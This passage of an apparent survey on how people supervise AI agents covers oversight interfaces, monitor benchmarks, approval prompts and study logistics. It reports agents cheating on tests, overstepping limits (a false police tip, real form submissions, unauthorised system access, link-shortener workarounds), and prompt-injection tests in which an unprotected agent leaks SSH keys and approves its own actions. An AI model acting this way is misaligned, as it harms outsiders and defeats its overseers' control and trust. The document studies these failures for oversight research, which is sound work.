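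The recorded runs contained good material for a harder test. In one, the agent was improving a prompt for answering medical questions and wrote the answers to the practice questions into it, which its instructions prohibited. It then scored 100% on the practice questions and 42% on the final test. In another, the agent used a sealed test twice. A user could correctly report both practice and test scores without realising that the agent had cheated.

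Zhao and colleagues do not report whether participants noticed this behaviour without help. A follow-up study could give people the same runs and ask only whether they would accept the work. If AgentGUI users rejected the dishonest run more often, without rejecting more of the honest ones, that would be evidence of better oversight.

### Feeling careful, checking and catching the defect

*Looks Fine to Me*, the coding study with 36 participants and planted defects, offers a way to describe the gap between these results. Dissanayake and colleagues separate three kinds of oversight:

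| Kind of oversight | What it means | How the team measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived | How carefully and successfully people think they checked | Ratings of confidence and thoroughness |
| Behavioural | What people visibly did to check | Reading code, running it, writing tests, questioning the agent |
| Effective | Whether people found and fixed the defect | Fixed or not fixed |

By these definitions, the new Magentic-UI display increased perceived oversight without increasing effective oversight. Perceived and effective oversight also differed in the coding study, where participants missed most of the silent defects but remained confident.

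Participants' confidence differed little between the hardest and easiest defects. It averaged 4.08 out of 5 on the task where only 1 of 12 participants fixed the defect, and 4.50 on the one where 9 of 12 did. Participants saw their results halfway through the study, but their average confidence on tasks with silent defects fell only from 4.17 to 4.09 afterwards.

Ratings of thoroughness were more informative, but only for comparing one person's checks with each other. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed another. On average, they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on a five-point scale for the defect they fixed. A low rating could therefore be a useful prompt to check again. The ratings would be a poor way to compare two supervisors, because people use the scale differently.

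Participants got better at checking during the study without checking more often. They went beyond the compulsory checks in about 92% of silent-defect tasks in the first half and 91% in the second, but the share of defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. In the second half, they tested something relevant to the requirements in 63% of tasks, up from 50%, and were much more likely to recognise a defect when they saw evidence of it.

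Seeing the earlier results may have made participants more suspicious, and one said that failing a task made them suspect a trap. Practice could also explain the improvement in the second half. A group that received no results halfway through would have helped separate these two explanations.

More skilled programmers also fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The share fixed did not rise with experience using AI agents. Frequent use of agents may therefore do little to prepare people to supervise them, at least if they don't know the underlying subject well.

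These were short Python tasks, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often programmers miss real bugs. Keeping the three measures separate would still be useful in almost any oversight study.

### Can a monitor reveal what the user never saw?

The specification display listed the agent's assumptions. Participants liked these lists and sometimes used them to find errors, but the researchers had to write them by hand. A working product would need a monitor, another program that reads the agent's work and picks out the choices a user should know about.

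Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) test this in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* with AgentMonBench, a benchmark for monitors of software-engineering agents. It has three parts of 100 examples each.

| Part | How the researchers made the examples | What the monitor has to find |
|---|---|---|
| SpecGAP | They removed 484 requirements from task documents | Important behaviour in the code that the remaining document leaves open |
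| SilentSwap | They made five changes to each code project without causing its existing tests to fail | Places where the code no longer does what the document describes |
| FeedbackTrace | They took real coding sessions and cut each one just before the user objected to something | The decision that the user should have had a chance to confirm |

FeedbackTrace is the closest to the problem users face. For example, an agent cleaning up a session might delete saved data the user wanted to keep. The monitor is given everything up to the user's objection and has to identify the decision and the evidence for it.

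The team tested eight models, which cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions when they read the original history. Sun and colleagues then used a program to organise the history by task, linking each request to the agent's actions and response. Every model improved, and the new range was 37% to 61%.

Long histories were a problem for monitors as well as people. With the original history, three of the models had an average success rate of 67% in the shortest third of sessions and 42% in the longest third. Organising the history raised the success rate in the longest sessions by only about 11 percentage points.

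The main test was easier than real monitoring in one respect, because the instructions told the models that every session contained a decision worth raising. The team therefore ran a separate test of three models, using 50 sessions that contained such a decision and 50 that did not. These are the results with the organised history:

| Monitor | Sessions correctly flagged | Sessions flagged unnecessarily |
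|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 16% |

Luna flagged nearly everything, so its alerts carried little information. GLM-5.3 was more selective but missed almost half of the important cases. At these rates, if only 50 sessions in 1,000 contained a decision worth raising, GLM-5.3 would produce 27 useful alerts and 152 unnecessary ones, while Luna would produce 47 useful and 798 unnecessary. The models ran with reasoning turned off or set to low, so they might do better with more reasoning.

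Sun and colleagues also connected their method to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and tried it on five tasks adapted from real failures. In one, the task was to find the best setting for a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, but the instructions didn't define "best". Without the monitor, Codex chose the setting with the highest accuracy and didn't check with the user first. Accuracy rose from 70% to 80%, but recall, the share of relevant cases the classifier finds, fell from 100% to 33%. With the monitor, Codex asked the user which measure mattered more. The team ran each task only once with the monitor and once without, so the results show that the monitor can help, but not how often it does.

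AgentMonBench also doesn't measure how people respond to a monitor's alerts. People might ignore alerts after too many false alarms, or treat a short list of assumptions as complete, much as the green ticks may have reassured people in the Magentic-UI study. Researchers could test this on an open platform by planting two undisclosed choices in a finished task and having the monitor reveal only one. If people with the monitor found the other choice less often than people without it, the alerts would be distracting them from mistakes the monitor missed.

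## What platforms can and cannot show compared with commercial products

Most people who supervise an agent use a commercial product for work that matters to them, often for months. The experiments described so far were mostly short sessions with a research system, a simulation or a recording. Companies sometimes run controlled experiments too, but companies and researchers normally observe different kinds of use.

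| | Open research platform | Company that sells an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets which design | Researchers assign people at random | Users mostly choose their own settings |
| The agent's mistakes | Researchers can plant them and know where they are | Real mistakes, many of which nobody has identified |
| Stakes | Usually none | Users' own files, money and deadlines |
| Length of use | Minutes or hours | Months |
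| Number of people | Usually ten to a few hundred | Hundreds of thousands |
| Models | Whatever researchers can obtain, often older | The newest, including unreleased ones |
| Records | Full logs that others can inspect | Huge logs, from which the company publishes summaries |
| Repeating the study | Other teams can rerun the code | Usually only the company can |

### The controls in commercial agents

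*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* examines 22 agent systems, both research projects and commercial products, and identifies six recurring features.

| Feature | What it offers the user | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Visible thoughts, plans and actions | A way to follow or retrace the agent's steps | The written reasoning may not match what drove the agent |
| Interruption and takeover | A way to stop the agent or do part of the task | An action may already be under way |
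| Watch mode | A requirement to watch while the agent uses a sensitive site, such as a bank | People can be present without paying attention |
| Custom rules | A choice of which actions need approval | The agent may misread an ambiguous rule |
| Editable memory | A way to correct or delete what the agent has stored | Developers can bury the control in a menu |
| Visible sandbox | A sign that the agent is working in an isolated environment | Few systems reveal whether the isolation still holds |

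Magentic-UI and its relatives cover much of this list, but none of the experiments described above tested watch mode or editable memory.

The paper recommends regulating such features partly because developers might otherwise remove them for convenience or under market pressure. Even if developers keep them, a product can change faster than researchers can study it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for approval by default before it ran commands or changed files. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made automatic review the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. A study of Claude Code's approval prompts that ended in July would describe a default that many new users no longer have.

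Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the replacement. Reading files and editing them inside the project need no review. For riskier actions, a classifier, itself a second language model, quickly decides whether to allow or block. If its first decision is to block, it reasons about the case before making a final decision. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to win approval. After a block, the agent looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the decision goes to the user, although the agent may ask sooner. Magentic-UI's action guard instead sends every action it considers risky straight to the user.

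### What usage data can and cannot reveal

Companies have far larger datasets than an academic team could collect. One analysis by Anthropic covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how supervision changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to above 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns (the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping) among new users to about 9% among experienced ones.

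Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy: experienced users stop approving every action and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but people who give up on the product early drop out of the later figures, so some of the change may reflect who stayed. More interruptions also don't necessarily mean closer attention, because a user who has turned off the prompts can no longer refuse an action when the agent asks and has to interrupt instead. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The data don't measure how many harmful actions users failed to interrupt.

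The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so short laboratory tasks are closer to ordinary use than they may seem. They are much less useful for studying the longest turns. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of Claude's plans. This suggests that people engage more with plans than with permission prompts, though they may reject a plan just to ask for a different one.

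By itself, the 97% approval rate is also weak evidence about safety. Suppose 10 of 1,000 prompts are harmful requests, and users refuse 30 prompts. The approval rate is 97% whether those 30 refusals include all 10 harmful requests or none of them.

The settings people choose are more informative. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off. By June 2026, about 48% of active command-line users had written a rule that let the agent run any shell command, or any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same thing. Yan's participants chose "allow" for only 10 of their 140 rules, but they were setting rules for one simulated day, before any prompts had interrupted them. A short study can therefore miss the broad permissions that people grant when prompts keep interrupting them.

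### One dangerous command and 1,053 testers

Anthropic tested whether people were reading the prompts by planting a mistake, as researchers do on open platforms. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved it.

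Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Automatic review blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers refused six that automatic review allowed, and neither stopped the remaining 110. People refused about 17% of the commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

These rates are much lower than those in the two experiments on approval prompts described earlier.

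| Study | What participants were doing | Harmful requests | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yan, approval of each action | Supervising a simulated assistant | 7 of 18 | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | Judging requests | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Anthropic | Coding with an agent | 1 per session | 13.6% |

Participants in the first two studies only had to judge the agent's requests, and harmful ones were common. Anthropic's testers also had to produce code, and they met one bad command among many ordinary ones. These differences probably explain much of the gap, although the people, the actions and the screens also differed. Even the exhausted reviewer in Turan's fatigue model catches 20%, which is more than Anthropic's testers caught at their best.

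The testers had no project of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than engineers working on their own machines. The comparison also omits legitimate actions.

In an earlier Anthropic test, automatic review wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic wrote then that automatic review would arguably be a step backwards for someone who carefully checks every action. The later test suggests that few people are that careful, but Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

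Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic review. This is weaker evidence than the planted command because users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because the percentages describe only flagged sessions.

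### What outsiders cannot check

Anthropic published the totals from its test without the individual records, so outsiders cannot check whether the commands resembled ones the classifier already handled well, or whether the decline over a session came from fatigue or from differences between testers. They also cannot show the same commands to people on a better-designed screen.

Anthropic itself has only a partial view of how people use its models. Claude produced the labels in the autonomy study, and privacy rules kept staff from reading the underlying data to check them. Anthropic estimates that 73% of tool calls through its public API had a human involved in some way, but this might miss cases where a customer's staff review the work later in a system Anthropic can't see.

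A company also chooses what to publish. Anthropic published the 13.6% result even though it reflects badly on the approval prompts the company had relied on until then. But the result also supported the company's imminent switch to a mode whose business users complete about 25% more code submissions.

Some outsiders get closer access. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes a pilot with groups the company chose: researchers at Stanford and Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models.

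METR's work on a different question shows how much such access can matter. In August 2026, Anthropic published a risk report that rated the chance of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR reviewed that part of the report in October, and its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, says that METR questioned the method but affirmed the conclusion.

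METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was not about approval screens, but a company's summary of how people supervise its product could mislead readers in the same way.

Withheld material does not always matter this much. METR states in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers four companies, that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where noted. In November, by contrast, METR disclosed that some key findings behind its conclusions about risk at Anthropic had been redacted (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Outside reviewers of usage data could make similar statements, which would at least warn readers when the public evidence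 is incomplete.

### Supervision at work

Interviews and long field studies capture habits that neither usage counts nor short experiments record.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* draws on interviews with 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers rarely watched an agent live, probably because they gave it small tasks and could look at the result soon afterwards. When they did notice a problem during a run, some found that correcting the agent didn't work, so they stopped it and started again with a new prompt. An experiment that has every participant watch a browser live therefore tests a kind of supervision that these developers rarely did.

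They also took shortcuts when checking finished work. Many treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct. Dissanayake and colleagues designed their silent defects to exploit this assumption. One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when the agents agreed. Another released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding it "looked legit". How closely people checked depended on the job. One developer approved every line of serious software, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. In most laboratory studies, the researchers choose the task, so they don't observe how people decide what to check carefully.

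Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners in mid-2026 and then ran a survey in which 107 people answered the questions about permissions. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that with three hours left before a deadline, they read nothing, check that the program runs and release it.

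Another interviewee refused several requests from Codex. The agent then stopped asking but kept working, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. Participants using Yan's scripted assistant never faced this situation.

These accounts are self-reported and may be generous. In the same survey, 70.1% of respondents said they paid close attention to permissions. Anthropic's testers were a different group, but their results are a reason to doubt that figure.

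Boredom takes longer to appear. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months. Besides teaching, the tutors reviewed at least five conversations a week between students and an AI learning assistant, and wrote feedback on its behaviour. The assistant, which 159 students used, answered questions but took no actions for them, so reviewing its work was simpler than supervising an agent.

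The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their feedback changed anything. It mostly did not, because the lecturer wanted to assess its quality first, and the researchers used it to update the assistant only once, in week nine. At the same time, they added a filter that let tutors pick more interesting conversations and a page for sharing them, which gave tutors a sense of community. Almost all the tutors then rated their mastery of the task higher, but they still doubted that their reviews mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that a better interface cannot make up for a system that does not respond to what its supervisors do.

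The study had eight tutors and no comparison group, so it cannot show how much each change helped. The researchers also did not measure how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors caught. But the study does identify a problem that a one-hour experiment would miss, because the session would end before the work becomes tedious.

### Whether a better screen is enough

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, by researchers at Hugging Face and the research institute Data & Society, presents the strongest version of the critics' case. It argues that supervising agents wears down the attention and skill it requires. Users have to do their own job while watching the agent. No interface fully makes up for exhaustion after hours of prompts, a lack of expertise, or an employer that rewards speed.

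If this is right, interface tests overstate how well people will oversee agents at work. Participants usually have time, clear instructions and permission to say no. An employee may have a deadline, a manager who wants the job finished and no authority to stop it.

The field studies support much of this, but they are not entirely independent, because Samir Passi co-wrote both the critics' paper and the interview study with developers. The claim about losing skills is less certain. Some of the evidence comes from other uses of AI, such as essay writing, and the critics' paper describes part of it as initial. The paper considers the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. It replies that agents, unlike search engines, act without waiting for someone to judge their results, and that they are improving too quickly for people to catch up. Settling this would take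 studies that follow the same supervisors for years.

Laboratory failures are informative even though the critics give good reason to distrust laboratory successes. If rested people with plenty of time miss a harmful action, tired employees will probably miss it too, unless having something to lose makes them more careful. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that green ticks made people more confident without helping them catch more errors. Someone judging that display by usage data might have called it a success, because users liked it and finished sooner.

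The critics themselves recommend a form of controlled test, in which employers plant known errors, which they call canaries, in an agent's output and check whether supervisors catch them. A supervisor who misses one could be given a break, a different task or more training. The critics warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the results to judge performance.

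### Which findings should carry over

Findings about what people notice on a screen are the most likely to apply to other models and products, because they depend on the reader's attention span, which stays the same when a newer model changes the agent's behaviour. People missed planted mistakes in coding, browsing and approval tasks, with several different models, and were often confident about work that was wrong.

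Exact rates are much less likely to carry over, given that they range from 13.6% to 60%. How often an agent makes mistakes, when it asks for help and how it handles an edited plan all depend on the model, so researchers should measure them again after each major release.

Rankings of oversight designs need care because designs with the same name can work differently. Yan's automated review did slightly worse than approval of each action, while Anthropic's did far better than people. These results are compatible because Yan's version left every case of overreach to the participant, while Anthropic's blocks dangerous actions itself.

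Researchers can put an open interface around a commercial agent, which would let them vary the screen and keep the logs while using the newest model. AgentGUI already offers experimental support for the software behind Claude Code, and a proxy like Yan's could show its own approval prompt before forwarding a tool call. Researchers would have to record the version of every component and make sure that the vendor's own prompts and classifiers did not interfere. Recordings of a commercial agent, such as those of Operator in the dark-patterns study, avoid this problem but can't respond to the user.

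In a security evaluation commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs gave Claude Code and Codex identical browser tools and tried 72 attacks ten times each. No attempts succeeded against the Claude models with automatic review, while 5.83% of attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's equivalent. The shared tools made the comparison fairer, but they left out the protections in each company's own browser extension, so the evaluation did not test either product as sold.

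Even when the Claude models ran without automatic review, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded. Switching the feature off was the only way to learn that the models themselves were responsible for nearly all of the resistance.

The low catch rate in Anthropic's test would be a good subject for a combined study. Company logs could provide an estimate of how often dangerous prompts appear. On an open platform, researchers could then give people real work and vary only that frequency, to learn how much it contributes to the low catch rate. They could try better prompts in the same setting, and an employer or vendor could test the best one with planted commands. In that last test, if each person saw one dangerous command, detecting a rise in the catch rate from 13.6% to 20% would take about 530 people per group, by the formula used earlier. Few university teams could recruit that many working programmers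 without a company's help.

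## Practical barriers to building and running a platform

Before a team has to find participants, it needs software that runs reliably, handles websites and keeps the agent's mistakes from affecting people outside the study.

### Keeping the software running

A platform that lets users pause an agent has to save enough information to resume the work from the same point. Magentic-UI saves the conversation and the agents' internal state, but it can't save the state of the websites they use. After an hour's pause, a shop may have sold the item or logged the user out. Mozannar and colleagues report that four of the twelve people who tried the system wanted to change a finished step and rerun the task from there. That is manageable for work on files, which AgentGUI can already restore. For websites, the nearest equivalent is a mock site that researchers can reset.

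Shared work is harder still, because the person's browser, the agent and the workspace often run as separate programs. Suppose a user changes the hotel in an itinerary while an agent spends ten seconds rewriting it. If the agent then saves its version of the whole document, it overwrites the user's change. Collaborative Gym passes notifications between the programs through a Redis server, a shared store that each program can read quickly, but a notification could still arrive after the model has started writing. To prevent lost edits, a team could number each version of the document and reject any change based on an old one.

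Eight of the twelve participants in the Magentic-UI study complained about delays while the system worked, more than raised any other complaint. Mozannar and colleagues attribute the delays to both the model and the application. Delays also affect the data, because eight participants took over the browser partly to deal with them. A log would record those takeovers as interventions even if the agent had done nothing wrong. Researchers can ask people why they stepped in, or replay a recorded run at a fixed speed if the study doesn't need a live agent.

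Some runs never finish properly. When Mozannar and colleagues measured running times on WebVoyager, they removed gaps of more than five minutes caused by stalled browsers and errors in the model service. They also excluded 88 of 651 runs as implausibly short or long. Researchers can clean up benchmark data this way afterwards, but a study participant who has spent the hour waiting can't easily start again. Some attempts in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also ran out of time or hit technical errors.

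A platform needs maintenance even between studies because its software and tasks go out of date. The 2025 version of Magentic-UI depends on AutoGen, which Microsoft no longer plans to add features to. One WebVoyager task was to find hotels in Rio de Janeiro for March 2024. The date was later changed to June 2025, which has also passed.

Even the same model can give different answers to the same question. Yan had a model classify ten difficult tools ten times each, and five of the tools got more than one label for the type of action. In the study with people, Yan avoided this by fixing every classification in advance. A team that needs a live agent can't fix the agent's responses in advance, but it can keep the same versions of the model, browser and harness until the last participant has finished.

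### Live sites, mock sites and stored copies

Handing a CAPTCHA to the user doesn't always work. Two of Magentic-UI's participants took over and still could not get past one.

Website owners can also block agents or forbid them in their terms of use. A participant's consent does not change those terms, so researchers should read them and ask the owner about anything unclear before sending dozens of agents to one site.

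Results are harder to score when content changes during a study. If an aquarium raises its prices halfway through, the answer that was correct for early participants is wrong for later ones. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues checked each result by hand, which is practical for a few dozen attempts but not for thousands.

| | Live website | Mock website | Stored copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent uses | The real site as it is that day | A site the researchers built | Pages or data saved from a real source |
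| Response to unexpected actions | Realistic | Limited to what the researchers built | Usually limited to what they saved |
| Same for every participant | No | Yes | Yes |
| Risk to outsiders | Real orders, messages and forms | None if the agent can't leave the site | None if the agent can't reach the original |
| Main burden | Blocks, changes and checking answers | Building the site | Collecting material that goes out of date |

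Shao and colleagues ran their simulated tests on fixed databases but gave real participants live services such as Google Maps. The databases made the tests repeatable but may have hidden some of the agents' trouble using tools. A team could therefore compare its designs on a mock site and then try the best one on a few live sites.

A practice copy of a website or form protects outsiders only if the agent can't reach the real one. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes an unreleased research model that had a practice copy of a government form. After the copy failed to load or the model accidentally closed it, the model submitted the real form instead.

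### Magentic-UI's containment and its security test

Magentic-UI runs its browser and code in Docker containers, which normally give programs access only to the files and connections that someone has made available, so an agent that looks for the user's private files should not find them. The agent's browser also has none of the user's saved logins. Users can set an allow-list of websites. To visit any other site, the agent must show the address, the page title and its reason, and wait for approval.

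Mozannar and colleagues tested these protections with 24 scenarios. Four were direct requests to do something risky, such as reading a private SSH key file, which can give access to other computers. Seven used social engineering, such as a fake browser update. Most of the others were prompt injections, which hid instructions for the agent in a file or web page.

| Configuration | Direct requests | Social engineering | Prompt injection |
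|---|---|---|---|
| Default protections | None succeeded | None succeeded | None succeeded |
| Protections disabled in the code, with GPT-4o | Not reported | None succeeded | Several kinds succeeded after testers varied the wording; no rate reported |

With the protections off, the testers got the agent to send out private SSH keys, create a lasting access key for a GitHub account and search email for one-time login codes. They also got it to log in to its own control page and approve its own actions. An approval prompt is useless if the agent can answer it, so the agent must not have access to the page where the user responds.

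The comparison shows that the protections matter but not which ones, because the team disabled them together. The team also did not report trying the reworded attacks on the protected version. The 24 scenarios are a small sample. Even if they were a random selection of attacks, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 12%.

In at least 17 of the scenarios, the default system stopped to ask the user about an action or a new plan. The team did not test whether real users would answer sensibly. In three of the four direct requests, the container was a second defence, because the file was not there even if the user approved. In the fourth, the agent printed its system settings, which can include secret keys, and the user was safe only because the container held no keys.

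### When a test affects outsiders

A container protects the user's computer, but not the websites that the agent can still reach. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published on 9 October 2026, describes cases in which Claude models did things on real systems that they should not have. Some of the websites involved belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies.

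The best-known case began on 18 July, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page, on a Philadelphia police site, had a form for submitting information about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the form, writing that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, and submitted it. The page had not described a suspect.

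An Anthropic AI model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Its instructions had prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. They did not prohibit submitting forms. In PhillyVoice's *An AI model's false tip to Philly police*, a law professor argues that the model treated any action not on the list as acceptable. A list of permitted actions would have been safer, since any action its writer forgot would stay blocked.

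According to the police department's timeline in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police*, Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after its model submitted it, and told the department on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable. The site had marked the tip as spam, and investigators never received it. Anthropic ended the automated test and added another check for future ones.

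Magentic-UI's action guard should have asked for approval here, because the judge's instructions list submitting a form as an action that needs it. But researchers approve every action automatically when they run benchmarks, so the guard would not have protected outsiders. An ethics board that looks only at risks to participants may also miss the problem, since the police and the victim's family never agreed to take part.

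In another test, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted real forms several times despite instructions to stop before the final submission, because it expected another confirmation page. Blocking only the button marked "Submit" would also fail on a site where "Continue" sends the form.

Anthropic describes most of these cases as persistence, meaning Claude worked around a restriction when it couldn't finish a task as given, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). For instance, several models used link shorteners to get around length limits in the tool that fetched web pages. An allow-list could have a similar gap if it permitted link shorteners without checking where each link led.

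Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, a reasonable precaution for automated tests. An oversight study that needs live sites could instead limit the agent to a few of them, block all submissions by default and have a researcher watch each session. Reading the logs the same day would avoid a delay like the one in Philadelphia.

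Teams also need to confirm that a supposedly offline test is offline. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models connected. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases. The company later scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

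Anthropic has since added a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. As a simpler check, a small team can try to open an outside web page from inside the container before each session and cancel the session if the page loads.

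### Ethics review, privacy and recruitment

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had approval from their company's internal ethics board. Yan worked independently, had no access to a board and received no formal review. Yan's safeguards were a consent screen, a simulation without real accounts, and the removal of identifying details from the published records. These suit a low-risk simulation, but a study with participants' real email or money needs an independent review. A researcher without a board could work with a university or pay a commercial review board.

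Screenshots are a particular privacy problem. Magentic-UI keeps its logs on the user's computer, but it sends browser screenshots to the model's provider, including anything the user has typed into a page. One participant was uneasy about giving the agent even a zip code. A screenshot of an inbox would also show messages from people who never agreed to take part.

Researchers can avoid most of this by giving participants an invented name, address and inbox. They can also run the model on their own hardware, which AgentGUI supports. Zhao and colleagues did both when they tested their automated manager on an invented patient record with local models. However, small local models make more mistakes, and possibly different ones, so the results may not apply to stronger agents.

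Deception is hard to avoid when researchers plant mistakes, because participants who know about the mistakes will look for them. Yan's consent screen, for example, described a study about working with an AI assistant. Researchers usually address such omissions by debriefing participants after the session, explaining what they concealed and why, and letting them withdraw their data. Debriefing is particularly important here because someone who has just approved a dangerous action may feel foolish or believe they caused real harm.

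Many of the studies described earlier drew on technology employees or university communities, who are easy to reach. Yan instead used UserTesting, a commercial panel, and excluded people who worked in the software industry. The panel produced 121 complete submissions in two days, and 113 remained after exclusions. This approach reaches people outside technology firms, though panel members may be more comfortable with unfamiliar software than the average person.

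Yan paid participants $10 for a session of about 11 minutes, or roughly $55 an hour. The eight people in the AgentGUI study were unpaid. Volunteers can be enough for a first look at an interface, but they will tend to be people who already find agents interesting.

### What a modest study might cost

Suppose a team wants to compare two approval prompts and needs 93 usable participants for each, as calculated earlier. The team could use a scripted simulation like Yan's or a live agent in a 30-minute session.

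A live session has a model fee. Providers charge by the token, a piece of text that is often shorter than a word. Assume that the agent calls the model 100 times, reading 20,000 tokens and writing 300 each time, at $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written:

**100 × (20,000 × $5 + 300 × $25) ÷ 1,000,000 = $10.75 per session**

The token prices are illustrative, and a team should replace them with its provider's current ones. The $10 payment in the table comes from Yan's August 2026 study, and the payment for the longer session is based on a similar hourly rate. The other assumptions are that the scripted study loses participants at the rate Yan's did, about a quarter of the live sessions fail, the panel fee is 30%, and a developer costs $2,000 a week.

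| | Scripted simulation | Live agent |
|---|---|---|
| People recruited | 200 | 252 |
| Payments to participants | $2,000 at $10 each | $6,300 at $25 each |
| Panel fee | $600 | $1,890 |
| Model fees | Close to $0 | $2,700 |
| Development | $8,000 for 4 weeks | $24,000 for 12 weeks |
| Total | **$10,600** | **$34,890** |

On these assumptions, development costs far more than the model. Halving the token prices would save the live study about $1,350, while finding software that cut development from twelve weeks to four would save $16,000. A much more expensive model or much longer runs would change this. If each session used ten times as many tokens, model fees would reach about $27,000.

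Researchers can reduce their model costs in several ways. Yan ran the automated reviewer once for each of the 18 actions before the study and reused its decisions for every participant. AgentGUI can run Claude Code through a subscription the user already has, so a small pilot may not need a separate pay-per-use account. An AI monitor can also add little to the bill, since the automated manager in Zhao and colleagues' experiment used at most 1% of the tokens.

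### Models that other teams can't use

Even a well-funded team can lose access to a model if the company that provides it withdraws it. After that, nobody outside the company can rerun the experiment exactly. Shao and colleagues listed the dated versions of the models they used, so another team can identify what it would need. Of their four models, only Llama 3.1 70B has publicly available weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Another team can keep a copy for as long as it has suitable hardware. Access to the other three depends on OpenAI and Anthropic.

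The strongest models may be unreleased, like the one that submitted the government form, and outside researchers ordinarily can't study how people supervise them. Researchers can test their interface with the best public model and ask a company to repeat the study internally, but they would then depend on the company for the results.

Researchers can use saved outputs to replicate some studies after a model is no longer available. Yan's published materials include the automated reviewer's prompt, inputs and decisions, so another researcher could show new participants the same decisions without access to Claude Sonnet 5. This works because the agent followed a script. With a live agent, others can use saved outputs to check the analysis or replay a session, but they would need the model to respond to a new participant's corrections.

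### Reusing other teams' work

Yan also released the permission proxy's code and tests, the labelled set of 120 tools, the participants' records without identifying details, and the analysis code. A team could use the labelled tools to test a better classifier without paying three people to label them again. The proxy supports only one tool server at a time, so a study that combined separate email and payment services would need more engineering.

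Collaborative Gym comes with a web application for sessions with real people, and Magentic-UI's code includes the team's benchmark tests. AgentGUI users can share a saved desk, so one team could plant a mistake in a half-finished task and send the desk to another team.

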